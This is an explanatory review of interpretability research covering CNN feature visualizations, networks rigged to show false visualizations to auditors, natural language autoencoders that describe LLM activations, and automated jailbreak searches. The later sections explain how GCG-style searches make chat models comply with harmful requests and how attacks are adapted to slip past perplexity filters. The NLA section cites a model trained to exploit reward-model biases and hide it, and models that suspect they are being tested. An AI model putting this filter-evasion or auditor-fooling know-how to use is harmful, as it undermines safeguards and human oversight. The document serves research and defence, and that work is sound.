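In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could use visualizations to predict activations in GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. The references were either photographs or visualizations made with Olah and colleagues' method.

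The first experiment had 10 participants. They were right 82% of the time with visualizations, 92% with photographs, and close to chance (50%) with no references. They also answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster and more confidently with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider: 72% with visualizations and 91% with photographs. With one reference image instead of 18, accuracy fell to about 65% for visualizations and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than other people, and using channels chosen for their clear visualizations made little difference.

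The photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how networks respond to natural images. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for this purpose, but visualizations might still help more with unusual inputs, such as adversarial examples. The test was also designed to be easy, with one photograph taken from each extreme of the channel's activation range.

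Olah and colleagues had argued that visualizations offer a different advantage by separating the causes of an activation from things that merely appear alongside them. Dog eyes usually come with dog faces, so photographs alone may not show which one a channel responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knew which feature caused the activation would choose the copy where it remained visible.

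The researchers recruited 323 people online and showed each group a different kind of reference image, or none. Accuracy was 67% with visualizations, photographs or a mixture of the two, 66% with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, and 60% with no references. Always choosing the copy that left the main object most visible would have scored about 63%. The visualizations helped a little, but no more than photographs did, even though their supporters expected them to have an advantage at this task. However, the covering squares were all the same size and shape, so the task could not test very precise knowledge of a feature.

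Fel and colleagues used a similar task with 174 participants and three networks. People who saw MACO's images predicted the networks' responses significantly better than people who saw images from Olah and colleagues' method. People who saw Olah and colleagues' images did not do significantly better than people who saw none. The more natural images were more useful here, which is evidence that requiring legibility can improve understanding even when it lowers activation. The experiment did not compare MACO's images with photographs.

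### Networks that produce false visualizations

A visualization shows how a network responds to an artificial image, and the network may respond differently to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks to exploit this difference. In one example, a neuron responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut.

The trick combines an existing feather neuron and donut neuron with a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from visualizations. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the feather signal and blocks the donut signal. When the input looks artificial, the circuit does the reverse. A visualization search starts from noise and never reaches anything like a real photograph, so its gradient always comes from the donut neuron.

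Geirhos and colleagues altered GoogLeNet so that the feature visualizations of its last-layer neurons showed any picture they chose, including the Mona Lisa. Altering the whole layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Their second method, which needs no classifier, adds components that stay inactive on photographs but switch on at the much higher activations that visualizations reach. In another network, this made the visualizations of all 512 channels in one layer look nearly the same, with no change in accuracy.

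This manipulation requires control of the network, so it matters most when an outside auditor inspects a model someone else built. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such an auditor should not rely on feature visualizations. For ordinary networks, the manipulation shows only that a readable image can be completely unrelated to how a neuron responds to photographs.

They therefore also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. For each class, they compared every layer's activations for a visualization with its activations for photographs. On their scale, 1 was the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, the activations for a visualization of a cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a cat as the activations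 for a photograph of a pizza would be.

The similarity rose in the last third of the network. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a picture can show a cat without the colors and textures of a photograph. But the mismatch extended into layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should resemble a photograph of one. The regularizers made the images readable to people without making the network process them like photographs.

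### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could learn from a perfect visualization. Suppose a person knows which images activate a neuron most and least, knows both activations, and wants to predict the activation for a new image. A guess halfway between the two known activations is off by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method that uses only this information can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee a correct answer about whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

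The problem appears even in very simple functions. Imagine an image with two pixels, p and q, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

neuron A = 0.9p + 0.1q

neuron B = 0.1p + 0.9q

Both neurons reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are 1 and their minimum of 0 when both are 0, so their visualizations are identical. But when p is 1 and q is 0, A's activation is 0.9 and B's is 0.1. For a linear function of two or more pixels, the extremes show whether each pixel raises or lowers the activation, but not by how much.

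The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and neurons in trained networks may be much more predictable. The participants reached 82% accuracy with visualizations, which shows that the images can carry useful information. The theorem already assumes that the search found the true maximum, whether or not that image is readable. Removing the regularizer to get a noisier image with a higher activation would therefore not give a better guarantee.

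### Visualizations as a source of hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualization useful for exploring a network, but they advise against using it to confirm a conclusion. Researchers can use a visualization to form a hypothesis about what a neuron detects, then test it on photographs, as Olah and colleagues did with the dog-fur neuron.

In another example, Nguyen and colleagues created synthetic videos that activated a network for recognizing human activities, and noticed that the frames did not flow smoothly from one to the next. This suggested to them that the network ignored the order of the frames. They found evidence for this by shuffling the frames of a real video, which hardly changed the network's classification.

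A synthetic image can also help researchers guess which parts of a photograph matter to a neuron. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a neuron, the grass may or may not matter. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a search starting from noise adds grass, the neuron has more likely learned to respond to it. An image used only to suggest hypotheses can be less faithful, since a wrong hypothesis wastes only the time spent testing it. Verbal descriptions of activations can also suggest hypotheses.

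### Starting from a real photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) offers a partial repair for the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found. The search starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise, and exaggerates whatever in it activates the chosen neuron or channel. It maximizes

a(x) − λ × ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h(x) is the set of activations in one of the network's layers. The penalty keeps the network's internal response to the new image close to its response to the photograph. The method applies the same random transformations to both images.

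The penalty worked best with an early layer, because this let the search strengthen details that were already visible. With a late layer, the search added distorted objects. When the penalty compared pixels, the search made faint changes across the whole image, much like an adversarial example. A very high λ leaves the photograph almost unchanged, while a very low one lets the search add new features everywhere.

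With suitable settings, the altered images passed the kind of test that ordinary visualizations had failed. Across the network's layers, their activations were more similar to those of real photographs of the class than the photographs' activations were to one another. The penalty improves on regularizers based only on how the image looks, because it measures how the network processes the image.

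The human experiment gave weaker support. It used photographs that strongly activated a feature but did not resemble the feature's usual top examples. People chose which of two similar photographs would also activate it. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with the top examples and 58.4% with accentuated images. The paper reports a statistically significant benefit, but even the best result was only 8.4 percentage points above chance.

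An accentuated image can also suggest a feature that was never in the photograph. When the search maximized the "school bus" score of a photograph of an iguana, it made the iguana look partly like a bus, although the original photograph had strongly inhibited that score. The amount of change doesn't reliably indicate whether the feature was present, because a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly may hardly change. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends showing only the areas that contributed to the activation in the original photograph. It judges those contributions against contributions across many photographs, so an image with no relevant feature can be left almost entirely blank.

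## Are readable descriptions of a model's activations true?

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method from 2026, describes in English what a language model's activations represent at a given moment. In tests so far, the descriptions often get the general theme right, but most of their specific claims are false. The score that guides training barely separates true details from false ones. Still, the descriptions sometimes contain information that is not in the text the model was reading, and auditors have found real problems by following up on these descriptions.

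### From activation to English and back

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, which researchers also call an activation. In the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the list has 3,584 numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to translate activations from one layer. The verbalizer V takes an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor R reads only z and tries to reproduce h. Training minimizes the average of

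‖h − R(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

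A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and guessing the mean every time gives 0.

Nothing in this objective requires the description to be readable or true. Readability comes from two regularizers. For the first, a "warm start" before reinforcement learning, the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.5 many text snippets, asked it what a model reading them would be thinking about, and trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on its summaries. The second, a KL-divergence penalty, keeps the verbalizer's wording close to its wording after the warm start. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

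In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose, much as an unregularized image search produces noise. Even with the warm start, writing quality fell steadily during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough optimization would eventually turn the descriptions into a code, but they have not seen this happen.

### Is the English a code?

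A description could read like ordinary English while the reconstructor relied on other cues, such as which of two synonyms was used. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to get most of its information from the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

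*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found much the same in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Having a model not used in the NLA's training reword a description typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting a description from a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, so word order matters somewhat. A few rewordings damaged the reconstruction much more, and nothing in their text distinguished them from the others.

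Private codes did appear in a simpler setting. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained NLAs on synthetic texts made from templates, so every fact in them was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements. For example, a verbalizer that wrote "red" for every blue object would earn full reward if the reconstructor had learned to turn "red" into the activation for blue. A separately trained reconstructor relied far less on the coded statements but still relied on the true ones.

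### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction is the wrong test of faithfulness. Reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, but a false description can contain that information too. They prefer tests that intervene on the model. In one such test, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then replaced an internal "Texas" component with a "California" one. The model answered "Sacramento". If the researchers had been wrong about what the component represented, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

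Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much false content an NLA can tolerate. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one with a warm start on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70 and the other 0.68. A judge model rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims as accurate, compared with 0.7% for the other. Reinforcement learning had also reduced the normal NLA's accuracy, from 21% after its warm start to 7.6%.

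Part of the reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A third NLA was warm-started on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, and still reached 0.67. The rest of the description can be mostly wrong without lowering the reward much.

Training removes content that is useless for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. The sentence took up space in descriptions with a length limit and, because it never changed, carried no information about the activation. A false sentence that varies with the activation can still help the reconstructor, so training can leave it in.

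Denamganaï measured the difference between identifying and explaining more directly. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï used the reconstructor to compare the NLA's description of that conversation with descriptions of eight others. The matching description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a model change a single claim in the matching description, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original gave a closer reconstruction than the altered version only 60.2% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval (47% to 73%) included the 50% expected by chance.

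The original reconstruction was off by about 22 degrees. Making one claim in the description false increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while lightly rewording the description without changing any of its claims increased it by 1.78 degrees.

This experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true. Where the original claim was false, replacing it with another false claim should make little difference, so the 60.2% may understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. But the reconstructor had access to the actual activation, which a human reader would not.

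### Which claims can a reader trust?

The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate than the small ones. According to Zhang and Turner, 64% of its claims about the theme of a text were accurate, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Yet the Opus NLA's FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of Zhang and Turner's much less accurate NLA. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges, but it doesn't support using FVE as a measure of truth.

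Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy for checking a single claim. Repetition is a more practical clue, because claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if replacing it with a false alternative made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA passed. This is a lower bound because the method misses a lot. In a related check, it detected only 28% of the topics that the activations did encode.

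The activations may not contain the details. Dingeto also trained probes, which are simple linear models that extract information directly from activations, and the probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general topic. A verbalizer that has learned to write detailed paragraphs may then invent the missing details.

One way to make the descriptions more accurate is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a judge model reward claims it could verify from the text and penalize false ones. Using this reward for the last fifty steps of training substantially improved accuracy, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. A reward for truth alone favors saying very little, because a statement such as "the model is processing text" is true of every activation.

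Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction can make an NLA less useful. Scores on every test they ran improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at revealing the method behind a silent math calculation and when a book was written. This resembles the overoptimization of reward models. They suggest that information useful for reconstruction crowded out information useful to an auditor.

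### Does the verbalizer just paraphrase the input?

An auditor may learn nothing new from an accurate description. In text inversion, a verbalizer works out the nearby text from the activation and then repeats or summarizes that text, which anyone with the transcript could do. NLA descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, and Denamganaï cites work by Audrey Anurin that found that released NLAs mostly act as summarizers.

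Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions can convey information that isn't in the prompt, in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used three versions of each of four open models, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. All three versions of a model read identical prompts, which contained none of the words. The NLA descriptions named the version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the prompts were identical, the information about the secret word must have come from the activations.

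Torrielli and colleagues' experiment also answers the objection that a verbalizer, which usually starts as a copy of the model it describes, might report its own knowledge instead of reading the activation. They used verbalizers trained for the original models, which had never learned the secrets.

Descriptions can also bring out things a model cannot easily report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's historical period. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions helped Qwen but may not contain anything a stronger model would miss in the text.

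*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested more widely whether an NLA still works after the model it is used on has been fine-tuned. For lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models, the FVE stayed about the same or rose. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word. The NLA became unusable on a Qwen model given extensive further training on code.

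They also subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gave the verbalizer the difference. Its descriptions named the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. The method did less well on three models trained to give harmful advice. An AI agent used the descriptions to try to work out what the training had changed, and its answers averaged 2.67 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 for answers based on the best rival method and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models.

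### Descriptions as leads in an audit

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages, which suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked for a cause and confirmed this hypothesis when they found faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language.

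In a controlled test, an AI auditor examined a model that had learned to exploit the known biases of reward models and to hide this. With an NLA, the auditor could find the root cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that splits activations into many separate components, did not reliably help. The result depended on the layer, since descriptions from NLAs for a later layer did not mention reward models at all. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so the auditor's success, unlike the result with secret words, does not rule out that the verbalizer drew on its own knowledge.

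Auditors also want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript for mentions of a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts contained one, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activations might only encode that a prompt looks artificial, which would produce the same pattern even if the model had no belief about being tested.

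Some claims in these descriptions can pass a test in which researchers alter the model's activations. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the description indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the output, but an auditor cannot run such a test on every sentence.

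Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and checking important conclusions by other methods. The title of Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which is a stronger claim. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who takes that phrase literally will treat a description as testimony, or the absence of a worrying description as proof of innocence.

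### Training the model to be easier to read

Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead of the verbalizer. The method, RECAP, is a form of decodability supervision, which means training a model so that simple probes can read chosen information from its activations. It adds small linear predictors to one layer and minimizes

language-modeling loss + w × error in predicting the chosen content

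where w sets how much the second term counts. The predictors learn from known facts about the text, such as whether a certain word appeared in it, so a false description cannot satisfy them.

Two simpler fixes had failed. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims led it to rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the score without grounding more claims. When the model was trained to make its activations resemble their reconstructions, the activations lost information that probes could previously extract.

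The language-modeling loss measures how poorly the model predicts each token on average, so any increase directly measures how much legibility worsens its predictions. In the synthetic setting, RECAP added 0.001 nats to the loss, new NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. Dingeto then applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. Keeping 64 chosen words readable added about 0.010 nats, or about 1% in perplexity, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. Keeping 512 words readable added 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or about 15% to 22% in perplexity.

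On Pythia, RECAP raised the share of words reported by the NLA that were really in the text from 6% to about 44%, so more than half were still absent. Given one true and one false claim from the NLA, a probe scored the true one higher 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it. When an adversary edited descriptions to include false words while keeping the reconstruction score high, the figure was still 95% with RECAP but fell to 51% without it. At least in this small model, checking the description against a probe is more reliable than reading it alone.

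The protection covers only content that developers choose in advance, and RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set. The protection also fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless developers keep the predictors in place. A probe shows only that the model stores a piece of information. When Dingeto altered the stored content directly, the model's behavior hardly changed, so a claim can be true of the activation without explaining what the model does.

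## What does a prompt search lose when its prompts must read like ordinary text?

An automated search for prompts that change a language model's behavior tends to produce gibberish. The first widely successful search method became ineffective when its prompts had to read like ordinary text. Later methods lost much less under the same requirement, so the early method itself caused much of the loss. Filters that reject gibberish make attacks harder to produce and block the ones that are easiest to recognize, but readable attacks still get through.

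### How a search over tokens works

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) with a search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It attaches a short string of tokens to a request and scores the string by how likely it makes the model to start complying. Tokens can't be adjusted slightly, so the gradient only suggests which replacements might help. The search tests a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats.

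GCG scored strings without regard to readability, and the ones it found were mostly a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. They got the open model Vicuna-7B to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. Strings found on open models also worked on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. All of these models are now years out of date.

Perplexity helps explain the jumble. For a text of t tokens, it is

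exp(−(1/t) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 30 tokens. By that measure there are about 30^20, or 3 × 10^29, ordinary-looking strings of 20 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings in total. Fewer than one in 10^60 therefore reads like ordinary text, and, as with images, nothing steers the search toward those few.

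### Perplexity filters

Gibberish is so improbable that developers can detect it automatically. A perplexity filter runs each prompt through a language model and flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. The weakness of this method is that a long prompt can hide a short string. If a prompt contains 20 gibberish tokens with a perplexity of 10,000 and 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 30, its overall perplexity is

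exp((20 × ln 10,000 + 180 × ln 30) ÷ 200) ≈ 54

which is unremarkable. With 1,980 ordinary tokens instead of 180, it would be about 32. Many filters therefore divide the prompt into short windows and check each one. At least one 10-token window in this example would contain nothing but gibberish and have a perplexity of 10,000.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on GCG's prompts for five open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among similar harmful requests without an adversarial string. The window filter caught every attack, and the whole-prompt filter missed only about 1% of attacks on one of the models.

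The filters also flagged many harmless prompts. On a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged about 6% and the window filter about 9%. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a filter that caught every attack and flagged 9% of everything else would raise about 90 false alarms for each attack it caught. Jain and colleagues call the filter heavy-handed when used alone and suggest checking flagged prompts further instead of rejecting them.

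Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, studied the causes of false alarms by measuring the perplexity of about 175,000 ordinary prompts with GPT-2, a small early language model. Nearly 90% of the GCG attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These ordinary prompts were often single words or short phrases, code, mathematics or text in other languages.

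Length helped separate machine-made attacks from ordinary prompts, because an attack consists of a full request plus a long string, while many of the strangest ordinary prompts are very short. A classifier that used both perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 attacks in a test set. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

### Searching for prompts that pass the filter

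An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can search for strings that avoid it. When Jain and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to GCG's score, the search could not make the strings both low in perplexity and effective. With a modest penalty, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the window filter. With a larger penalty, the strings worked no better than having no string at all. Shorter strings passed more often, but the window filter still caught about two thirds of them.

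This seemed to show that requiring readable prompts greatly weakens an attack. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) then used a search that builds a prompt from left to right, as a language model writes, instead of replacing tokens in a fixed-length string. Replacing an early token can spoil the rest of a sentence, which may be why it was so hard to produce readable text with GCG.

On Vicuna-7B, GCG's strings succeeded on 96% of new requests without a perplexity filter and on none with it. When GCG included a perplexity penalty, the filter reduced its success rate from 87% to 21%. The left-to-right search succeeded on 88% with or without the filter. Its strings had an average perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for real users' prompts. A filter strict enough to reduce the search's success rate below 60% would have flagged more than 90% of ordinary prompts.

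Requiring readable strings therefore lowers the attacker's success rate by about 8 percentage points. That figure is uncertain because Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer did not begin with a known refusal phrase. When they checked answers by hand, they found that this rule had overstated success on Vicuna by about 10 points.

### A filter based on pairs of tokens

Results like these are hard to compare, because each study measures fluency with a different language model. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, used a simpler measure that stays the same whichever model is under attack. They counted bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens, in a trillion tokens of text. The estimated probability of token b after token a is

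count of "a b" ÷ count of "a"

with 1 added to the count of every pair so that unseen pairs do not get a probability of zero. The filter computes perplexity from these probabilities in every 8-token window. Anyone can look up which pairs made a prompt suspicious, and the filter contains no neural network for an attacker to fool.

Boreiko and colleagues chose a perplexity threshold of 38,276, which lets 99.9% of real text through. This is very lenient, since a model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have a perplexity of only 32,000 on any text. A string can pass this filter and still make little sense to a person.

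They adapted five attack methods to the filter and tested them on ten open models. GCG and PRS search directly over tokens, while the other three are designed to favor fluent text. The AutoDAN in the table is different from Zhu and colleagues' method of the same name.

| Method | Average success without the filter | Average success after adapting to it |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
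| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The original versions of PRS and GCG almost never got past the filter. Once adapted, they kept most of their success, and PRS still did far better than the methods designed to produce fluent prompts. PRS places the request inside a fixed template, which may explain part of its lead.

A stricter filter reduced the attack's success rate much more. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, one of the more resistant models, PRS succeeded 90% of the time with no filter, 62% with the lenient one, and at most about 25% with the stricter one. The stricter filter also rejected about 5% of real text, which would be unacceptable for many services.

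What counts as ordinary text also depends on the language. The bigram counts came from a collection that was officially English-only. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 requests, the lenient filter rejected 29% of the German versions, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish, compared with 0.3% of the English originals and none of the Chinese.

Researchers disagree about the value of a filter that slows attacks without stopping them. Adapting PRS to the bigram filter took about 1.5 times as much computation as attacking without a filter. Adapting it to a window filter based on Llama 2's own perplexity took about seven times as much, for the same 62% success rate. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the second filter gives a false sense of security, because an attack that runs out of computing time looks like one that cannot work. They make the same criticism of earlier results from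 Jain and colleagues, who had argued that a defense is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. Both points are reasonable, but a sevenfold increase would probably not stop a well-funded attacker.

### Fluent dreaming

The same kind of search can help researchers study a model. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched for text that strongly activates a chosen neuron, much as feature visualization searches for images. They used the same kind of penalized score, with perplexity as the measure of unreadability:

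activation − λ × ln(perplexity)

Nobody knows the best λ in advance, so the search ran with eight values at once. It returned a Pareto frontier, a set of prompts in which none was both more fluent and more activating than another.

The table shows part of the frontier for one neuron in the second layer of Pythia-12B, an open language model. Each prompt is 12 tokens long. Passages of that length from the model's training data typically have a perplexity of about 40, and few exceed about 365.

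| Perplexity | Activation |
|---|---|
| 82 | 2.59 |
| 263 | 3.93 |
| 549 | 4.71 |
| 2,057 | 5.89 |
| 9,698 | 6.22 |
| 156,520 | 6.71 |

The most fluent prompt in the table reached only 39% of the highest activation. Most of the increase in activation came before perplexity reached about 2,000, and raising perplexity further to 156,520 added little. The amount of activation lost to fluency varied greatly between neurons. One neuron in the 17th layer reached 3.03 at a perplexity of 94 and only 3.62 at 7,854, so its fluent prompt kept 84% of the activation.

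These are the best prompts the search found, and better ones may exist. In 60 runs on another neuron from different random starting points, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A single run can therefore greatly overstate or understate how much activation is lost by requiring fluent prompts.

Thompson and colleagues also compared the search with a simpler method, scanning 100 million tokens of real text for the most activating passages. They used 350 random directions in the model's activations as targets. The search found higher activations than the scan when there was no limit on perplexity, but the scan did slightly better when they allowed only prompts about as fluent as the training data. This resembles the finding that photographs help people understand image classifiers at least as well as visualizations do.

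The search was more useful for behavior that rarely shows up in real text. One neuron responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." The search found that it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple", and even more strongly to several such phrases in a row. At ordinary levels of fluency, the search's prompts activated this neuron more strongly than the best passages from 500 million tokens of real text. But the strongest prompts gave an incomplete picture, because the neuron also responded, though more weakly, to many unrelated prompts.

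### Do readable prompts work better on other models?

Commercial developers don't usually publish their models' weights, so an attacker has to search on an open model and hope that the prompt also works on the commercial one. Zhu and colleagues searched on Vicuna-7B alone and tried the resulting strings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The readable strings got GPT-3.5 to comply 66% of the time, compared with 17% for GCG's strings. On GPT-4, the rates were 29% and 0%.

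A prompt search run on one model can exploit quirks that other models lack. Models learn from similar text, so a prompt that works through ordinary language may rely on something they share. If so, requiring readability acts as a useful regularizer, and the attacker gains more from better transfer to other models than they lose on the original model.

But gibberish can transfer to other models too. Zou and colleagues reached their much higher rates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by searching on several models and many requests at once, which also discourages strings that work only because of one model's quirks. Boreiko and colleagues found that transfer remained high for most target models with both a strict and a lenient filter. Readability seems to help most when the attacker has only one model to search on.

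### What gibberish means to a model

In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), Melamed, McCabe and colleagues asked whether a prompt has to make sense to people to have its intended effect. They had a model generate 100 outputs from an ordinary prompt, then searched for a different prompt that made those outputs as likely as possible. This approximately minimizes the KL divergence between the two prompts' output distributions.

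One of the original prompts was a request to describe how stars form. The search found a garbled string, an "evil twin", whose outputs diverged from the original's by 4.4. Given the same 100 outputs, GPT-4 produced a clear question about what leads to new stars, but that question's divergence was 16.3. Across 100 prompts, a search that started from GPT-4's version found a closer match than that version 92% of the time.

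Adding a fluency penalty made the match worse in about 70% of cases. The original prompt is readable and has a divergence of exactly zero, so a readable prompt with a perfect score existed in every case, but the search with a penalty failed to find it. Limiting the search to tokens that occur in English text, about half the vocabulary, did not significantly change the match, although the prompts contained fewer strange characters.

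The twins also worked on other models. GPT-4 judged that the answers fully addressed the original prompt for 62% of the twins when it answered them itself, 75% when Gemini Pro did, and 36% when Claude 3 Haiku did. These models must have extracted a good deal of meaning from text that people find unintelligible.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied 208 garbled prompts of 10 tokens, each of which made Pythia-6.9B continue with a particular sentence. About one token in five could be removed without changing the continuation, probably because the search had to fill all 10 positions. The last token almost always mattered, and it usually led naturally into the first word of the continuation. Some of the other tokens were keywords loosely related to the continuation, and others were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace.

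Melamed and colleagues found that replacing a token disrupted a twin more than it disrupted an ordinary prompt, but they always used the same replacement, a marker for an unknown word. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 replacements at each position and found that about three quarters of the tokens had at least one harmless substitute, which partly disagrees with the earlier result. The tokens they marked as important tended to have far fewer substitutes, so people can partly understand these prompts. But the researchers had already seen the continuation, which a person checking an unknown prompt would not have.

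Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested more directly whether models can read garbled text. They rewrote short passages as strings that looked like noise to people but that two small models could translate back. They then gave five other models the strings and asked questions about them in plain English. Some passages described things that do not exist, so the models could not answer from memory. The models answered 80% of the questions about these passages correctly from the garbled versions, compared with 98% from the originals and 54% from versions with shuffled words and added symbols.

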